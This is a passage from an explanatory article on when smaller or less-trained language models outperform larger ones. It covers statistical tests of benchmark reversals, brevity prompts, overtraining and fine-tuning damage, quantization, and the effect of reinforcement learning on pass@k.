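A net lead of five is often weak evidence. In nearly half the reversals (183), the smaller model led by only five to seven, and most of these leads could easily be due to luck. These reversals typically involved about 26 disagreements. If a coin toss decided each one, the smaller model would lead by six or more 16% of the time.

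### How many reversals pass a stricter test

Of the 375 reversals, 133 had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would show a lead at least that large by chance less than 5% of the time. But across 10,434 comparisons, chance alone could produce up to about 520 such results.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, and keeps the first k results. This aims to keep the expected share of false findings among those results below 5%.

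Setting m to 375 lets 54 reversals pass. But the researchers picked those 375 comparisons because the smaller model was ahead, so it is fairer to set m to 10,434, the total number of comparisons. Then only 16 reversals pass, and the last of them must have a p-value below about 0.00008. By the same standard, the larger model has 2,478 clear wins, about 155 for each clear win by a smaller model.

The other 359 reversals aren't necessarily due to luck. Many parts of the benchmarks have only a few dozen questions, too few for a difference to reach such a strict threshold even if the smaller model is truly better.

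Thirteen parts showed reversals in at least three of the four families, and Multi-view Reasoning, a part of BLINK, showed them in all four. If each family's reversals had fallen at random among the 222 parts with enough questions, about four parts would have shown them in three or more families. The number expected by chance is probably somewhat higher, because a lead of five is easier to reach on a part with 400 questions than on one with 20. Still, five of the 13 parts come from BLINK, which has only 14 parts, so the reversals seem to cluster in certain kinds of visual task.

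### Size is not the only difference

*On the Limits of Scale* ranks models by total parameters, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen that did badly on Jigsaw is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion for each token. It may have taken less compute to train than the 4-billion-parameter model, depending on how much data was used for each. But the 4-billion-parameter model also beat a standard 32-billion-parameter Qwen on Jigsaw, where it was right in 44 of their 55 disagreements, so a difference in training compute can't be the whole explanation.

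When the researchers kept only pairs in which the larger model used at least twice as many parameters per token, 239 reversals remained in 8,214 comparisons (2.9%). Eleven of the 13 recurring parts still recurred.

Besides training data and post-training, models in the same family can differ in their vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. In 104 of the 375 reversals, the two models had different types of encoder. In the InternVL cases among these, the larger model's encoder was about 20 times the size of the smaller one's, so a weaker encoder can't explain the larger model's errors. The three Gemma models all use the same encoder and still produced 26 reversals.

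No model family in the study was as tightly controlled as Gopher or Pythia, so the results are better evidence of what happens when a user switches to a larger model than of the effect of compute alone.

As with the GPT-5.6 models, reversals were rarer between models of very different sizes. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, they found nine reversals in 666 comparisons (1.4%). The InternVL family, whose largest model has 241 times as many parameters as its smallest, had none.

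### What happens when the test is repeated

The researchers ran six of their ten strongest reversals again on different computers. The scores in the table come from the second run.

| Test | Smaller and larger model | Score from guessing | Smaller model | Larger model | Net lead, first run | Net lead, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Qwen 4B, 30B | 50% | 80.7% | 64.0% | 36 | 25 |
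| Jigsaw | Qwen 4B, 32B | 50% | 80.7% | 60.7% | 33 | 30 |
| Jigsaw | Molmo 4B, 8B | 50% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 31 | 32 |
| Forensic Detection | InternVL 2B, 30B | 25% | 23.5% | 2.3% | 30 | 28 |
| Multi-view Reasoning | Qwen 8B, 32B | 50% | 51.9% | 24.1% | 30 | 37 |
| Multi-view Reasoning | Qwen 2B, 32B | 50% | 51.9% | 24.1% | 29 | 37 |

Individual leads changed by up to 11 between the two runs, but they add up to 189 in both, so these reversals evidently weren't due to chance in a single run. But the second run used the same models and questions, so it can't show whether a new set of jigsaws would give the same result.

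In the bottom three rows, the smaller model did no better than guessing and came out ahead only because the larger model did far worse. Some Multi-view Reasoning questions show two frames from a video and ask whether the camera is moving left or right. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen was right on 24% of this part, so choosing the opposite of its answer every time would have scored 76%. It may detect the movement but get the direction wrong. Small models beat larger ones on some Inverse Scaling Prize tasks in a similar way.

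The order of the options also affects the gap between the models. When the researchers swapped the two options in every Jigsaw question, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen's lead over the 32-billion-parameter one shrank from 30 to 9. The smaller model stayed ahead in every reordering they tried for the six pairs.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

In the main test, the prompts for multiple-choice questions asked for just a letter. The researchers then retested both models in each of the 375 reversals with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model kept a net lead of at least five in 96 cases, and the larger model gained a lead of at least five in 101. In the other 178, neither model led by five or more.

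With reasoning, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.2 points on average and the smaller model's fell by 3.9, so the gap closed partly because the smaller model got worse.

The smaller model's lead would probably have narrowed even if reasoning had no effect. The researchers picked these cases because the smaller model was ahead, so it had probably been lucky in many of them, and its lead would tend to shrink when the models were tested again. This effect, called regression to the mean, would matter most for the many small leads. But the researchers repeated the original prompt only for six of the strongest leads, so the results can't show how much of the change in the other cases came from reasoning.

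The results also varied by subject. Only 8% of the reversals on MMMU's main test, which has university-level questions, remained when the models reasoned step by step, compared with 42% on BLINK. Reasoning may help less when the hard part is seeing what is in the picture. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen's lead over the 235-billion-parameter one on Forensic Detection fell from 20 to 16, while the 8-billion-parameter version's lead rose from 14 to 17.

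### Asking for shorter answers

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* argues that large models sometimes do worse than small ones because they write too much. The paper reports results for 31 language models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion.

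Three small models and four large ones then attempted those 115 problems again, with prompts asking for brief answers.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt removed two-thirds of the gap, mostly by improving the large models. Their median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78. The study concludes that large models can solve these problems but get them wrong because they elaborate needlessly.

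That conclusion is too strong, because the way the study chose its problems would produce much of this pattern anyway. The stated number of large models is 11, but the study's list contains only four with 70 billion parameters or more, alongside 19 with 10 billion or fewer. With four models, one mistake lowers the group's average by 25 points. If all 23 models had the same 80% chance of solving a problem, independently of each other, the small group would still beat the large group by more than the study's five-point threshold on about 37% of problems.

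The actual figure was only 7.7%, presumably because large models were usually better. Even so, many of the 115 problems could be on the list by chance. The study reports that the gap on those problems is highly significant, but it tested this with the same answers it used to select them, so it was almost certain to find a significant gap.

If large models did badly on a problem partly by chance, they will tend to do better on it with almost any new prompt. Regression to the mean could therefore raise their scores and lower those of the small models, as happened here. The large models in the second experiment also started with a bigger gap than the full group (44.2 points against 28.4), and the study describes its two-thirds reduction as an upper bound. A better experiment would have tested the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems and compared it with a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity.

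Two of the four "large" models in this experiment, with 67 billion and 32 billion parameters, were also below the study's cut-off. Llama 3.1 405B did improve, from 41.5% to 67.2%, but stayed below the small models' average.

The marking method may also account for some of the gain. The study cut off answers at 512 tokens and marked an answer wrong if its program couldn't find a choice or number in it. For multiple-choice problems, the brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence, which makes the choice easier to find. In a manual check of 200 random answers, the program had read 98.5% correctly, but unreadable answers could be much more common on problems selected because large models failed them.

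The claim that brevity reverses the ranking of small and large models depends on two benchmarks that contributed 24 of the 115 problems. The large models moved ahead by 7.7 points on GSM8K (13 problems) and 15.9 points on science questions from MMLU (11 problems). On BoolQ (34 problems), the small models' lead grew slightly.

Longer answers narrowed the gap in one study, where the vision-language models had started with almost no reasoning, and shorter answers narrowed it in the other, where the language models had started with a great deal. Given those starting points, both effects could be real. The large language models also did better with brief reasoning than with none. But regression to the mean would narrow the gap in both studies, whichever way the prompt changed.

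### Easy questions that larger models still miss

Larger models can also improve on hard questions while still getting easy ones wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They ranked the questions by how hard people expected them to be.

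Larger and more heavily post-trained models got more questions right overall, but they still made errors at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. None of the LLaMA models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, answered 60% of even the easiest questions correctly.

This doesn't show that smaller models were better on the easy questions. Zhou and colleagues did not count the questions that only the smaller model got right, and there can be such questions even when the larger model is just as capable. If two models each get 90% of easy questions right and their errors are independent, the smaller one will be right and the larger one wrong on 9% of them.

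Among the tested models without post-training, the share of wrong answers rose with training compute because larger models answered more often. Post-trained models answered more often still. A scoring rule that penalises a wrong answer more than no answer could therefore favour a smaller model. However, when smaller models failed to answer, it was often because they produced text that didn't address the question, not because they were cautious.

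The main study left out models that reason at length. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures by OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For example, o1-preview unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". These hand-picked examples from 2024 models show that such errors persisted, but not how common they were or whether today's models still make them.

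### Which reversals remain

When only the smaller model answers a question correctly in a single run, the result is usually too noisy to show that it is better at that question. Most reversals with a net lead of five to seven are also too noisy to show this. The prompt probably explains many of the other reversals, but neither study that changed the prompt separated its effect from regression to the mean.

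A few reversals are hard to dismiss. Even with step-by-step reasoning, 18 of the 375 vision-language reversals passed the test after correction for the number of comparisons. Faulty answer keys explain only a minority of the disagreements behind the original reversals. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly, and judged by majority vote that the larger model had made a real error on 84% of them. The true share may be higher, because the researchers included extra questions that an AI judge had flagged as faulty.

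## Ways of adding training compute that weaken some abilities

A developer can spend a larger training budget on more parameters, more text or another stage of training, and the choice affects which abilities improve. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher show how much this choice matters. DeepMind trained both with about the same amount of compute, but gave Chinchilla more text and fewer parameters.

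Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on most of the 62 BIG-bench tasks that Hoffmann and colleagues used, averaging 65.1% on the BIG-bench tasks against Gopher's 54.4%. It did worse on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks, and half of these eight were in mathematics or logic. The four BIG-bench tasks were dark humour detection, ambiguous headlines, mathematical induction and logical arguments.

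Across both benchmarks, Chinchilla did better in 109 of 119 comparisons, or 92%, close to Gopher's 89% against smaller models in its family. Dividing the same budget better can therefore improve results on nearly every task. DeepMind also made small changes to the mix of text, the tokenizer and the method of adjusting the parameters, so some of Chinchilla's advantage may come from those.

A budget badly divided between model size and training data can waste most of its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law predicts that a model with 16 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens would match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. Going from that model to Gopher would therefore quadruple the compute without improving text prediction. Choosing a better model size avoids this problem.

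In other cases, the extra training itself does damage, or makes a model easier to damage later.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning more harmful

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned every version on the same conversations but chose the learning rate for each one separately. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

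Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of training. The 3-trillion-token version used 30% more training compute than the 2.3-trillion-token version, but after fine-tuning it did about 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a school science test. Overall, the fine-tuned model was only about as good as one trained on 1.5 trillion tokens before fine-tuning.

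Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its parameters. To test this, they trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Eventually, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

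Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature.

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and the curvature is how sharply the loss rises in the direction they move. In the hypothetical example below, longer pretraining lowers the loss by 0.05 but doubles the curvature.

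| Loss on pretraining text | Shorter pretraining | Longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| After fine-tuning that moves the parameters half as far | 2.53 | 2.50 |

Halving the distance cuts the damage by three-quarters, so the longer-trained model is ahead again. But the model may also learn less of the new task from the smaller change. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the new task, on four of the six fine-tuning sets the small models still got worse at predicting ordinary text with long pretraining.

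The effect was not observed in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid the effect, because OLMo-7B was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B began to get worse at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter.

### Is the amount of text to blame?

Later studies attribute more of the problem to how developers end pretraining, which is usually by gradually lowering the learning rate to reduce the loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how much small random changes to the parameters altered a model's predictions. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also became more damaging at that point.

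Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the amount of text alone, drives overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models are harder to explain this way, because the longer-trained models were still more sensitive even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. The learning rate could still be responsible, since longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

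Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by leaving the learning rate high for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points lower than the best model whose learning rate had fallen, but 1.1 points higher after both were fine-tuned. The gain at 1 billion parameters was only 0.3 points, which could easily be luck, but further experiments with an extra stage of training before fine-tuning gave gains of 0.8 and 1.1 points.

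Watts and colleagues tried to reduce the curvature directly. At each step, their method first moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, then calculates the adjustment from there. This favours parameters that still work well after small changes. It roughly doubles the computation per step, but they needed it only near the end of training. They used it for 50 billion tokens of extra training on a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. When fine-tuned on mathematics, the resulting model lost 31% less of its abilities than one given ordinary extra training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes another remedy, shrinking the parameters more strongly during pretraining.

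A developer can therefore avoid most of this loss. A larger budget doesn't require longer training, so the simplest way is to fine-tune an earlier saved version of the model and spend the remaining compute on a larger one. Keeping the original model alongside the fine-tuned one also preserves the old abilities, but someone then has to choose which model handles each request.

### Storing parameters at lower precision

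Developers often round a model's parameters after training to save memory, which is called quantization. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EfficientLLM*, found that 4-bit storage cut memory and energy use by a factor of up to 3.9, while average test scores fell by 3–5%.

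Rounding is another small change to the parameters, so it could also do more damage to models that have trained for longer. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured this in more than 1,500 rounded versions of Pythia models, taken from different points in training. The fitted formula was

added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per parameter. Ten times as many tokens make the damage about 3.4 times as large, while ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 41%. If a developer increases both tenfold, which takes 100 times the compute, the damage roughly doubles.

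Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about longer training from 465 training runs in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. In their formula, though, the damage from rounding depends mainly on tokens per parameter, so increasing tokens and parameters tenfold each would change it little. The two studies therefore disagree about whether rounding does more harm when a developer spends a larger budget evenly on model size and training text.

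They agree that too much text for one model size can backfire. With the size and precision fixed, the part of the rounded model's loss that depends on training text has the form

B/D^β + kD^γ,

where k and γ describe the damage from rounding. The first term falls as the model sees more text and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at

D = (βB/γk)^(1/(β+γ)).

Past that point, more training still improves the original model but makes the rounded one worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest models at high ratios of tokens to parameters.

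As with fine-tuning, a later study attributes the damage from rounding more to the learning rate than to the amount of text. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage changed little over roughly 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate fell.

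They also trained 160-million-parameter models on between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant until a final drop. Rounding did about the same damage to all of them. When they instead lowered the rate gradually throughout training, as Kumar and colleagues had, the damage again grew with the amount of text. This is good evidence that the earlier formulas confused the effect of more text with the effect of the learning-rate schedule, so they probably shouldn't be used to predict the damage in models trained with other schedules.

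Developers can reduce the damage from rounding by using a higher learning rate or averaging several saved versions of a model. In one experiment by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, the averaged model was worse than the usual kind at full precision but better after rounding to 3 bits. The method that Watts and colleagues used against forgetting also reduced the damage from 4-bit storage by 40%.

Developers can also easily avoid this loss by keeping the full-precision model and rounding a copy. They can then run the original where accuracy matters most and the rounded copy where memory is scarce. A longer-trained model could still perform worse than a shorter-trained one if both must run at 3 or 4 bits, so anyone comparing them fairly has to state the precision.

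### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes correct attempts more likely. This usually raises the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, but may lower the share it solves at least once in many attempts.

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

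pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The table gives the average pass@k over both problems.

| Attempts | Before training | After training | Attempts split equally between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% | Not possible |
| 10 | 58% | 50% | 55% |
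| 256 | 99.7% | 50% | 96% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, reinforcement learning improved a 32-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy, but the original model was about 9 points ahead when each had 128 attempts. As training continued, first-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

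With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain why the original model solved a wider range of problems, at least on these fairly easy ones.

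*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the original model rarely solves. During training, a model may attempt each problem only a few times. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, then about 85% of the time, eight attempts will produce no correct solution to reinforce. Training can then strengthen a wrong approach before a right one appears.

### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

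Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already reach the trained models' solutions. Yang (2026), an independent researcher, largely agrees. *What Outcome RL Buys* compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, which could already reason at length. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change in first-attempt scores came from how often the model finished within it. With a looser limit, training mainly made the models more reliable.

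The trained model gained at most 2.1 points from problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts, after subtracting those that only the original model had solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. Eight attempts can't measure the range of problems a model could solve in hundreds of attempts, but these results suggest that many apparently new abilities reflect greater reliability or chance.

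Greater reliability alone can matter a great deal on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts, without having learned a new kind of step.

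Training can also help a model solve problems that the original model never solved in 256 attempts, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Some of these gains would occur by luck even without training, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 40% chance of solving it in a second set of 256. But in a further experiment, training the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Luck in choosing the problems can't explain that increase.

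The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts. Within 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had little room left to improve.

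This result also counts against a strong reading of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a mathematical study whose subtitle states that every first-attempt gain comes with a loss at many attempts. Its proof covers an idealised model that only moves probability between a fixed set of strategies, whereas real training can also make each strategy more reliable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the outcome depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, but may add abilities on tasks at the edge of its competence. The contrast between Yue and colleagues' mathematics results and *AuXSpec* is consistent with this explanation, though the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

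Developers can limit the loss in several ways. Stopping training earlier keeps more of the model's original range but gives up some first-attempt accuracy. Training on a larger share of problems the model rarely solves can widen its range, and Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can too. Keeping both models also works well, as the last column of the table shows, but it requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer among many attempts, such as a program that runs the code. The narrower range may not matter much to a user who sees only one answer.

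### Longer reasoning is a different kind of compute

Extra computation after training can also hurt performance. In Gema and colleagues' fruit-counting test, Claude Opus 4 made more mistakes when it reasoned at length. The same trained model gave the short and long answers, so training compute did not cause the difference. A developer can avoid this drop in accuracy by limiting reasoning on easy questions, without retraining the model.

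Yang found that reinforcement learning with a high limit on answer length trains models to write longer solutions. One of them, Polaris-1.7B, was cut off by the length limit more often than the model it was trained from, even at the limit used in its training. On a test with a tight limit, a model with more training can therefore score lower because it doesn't finish.
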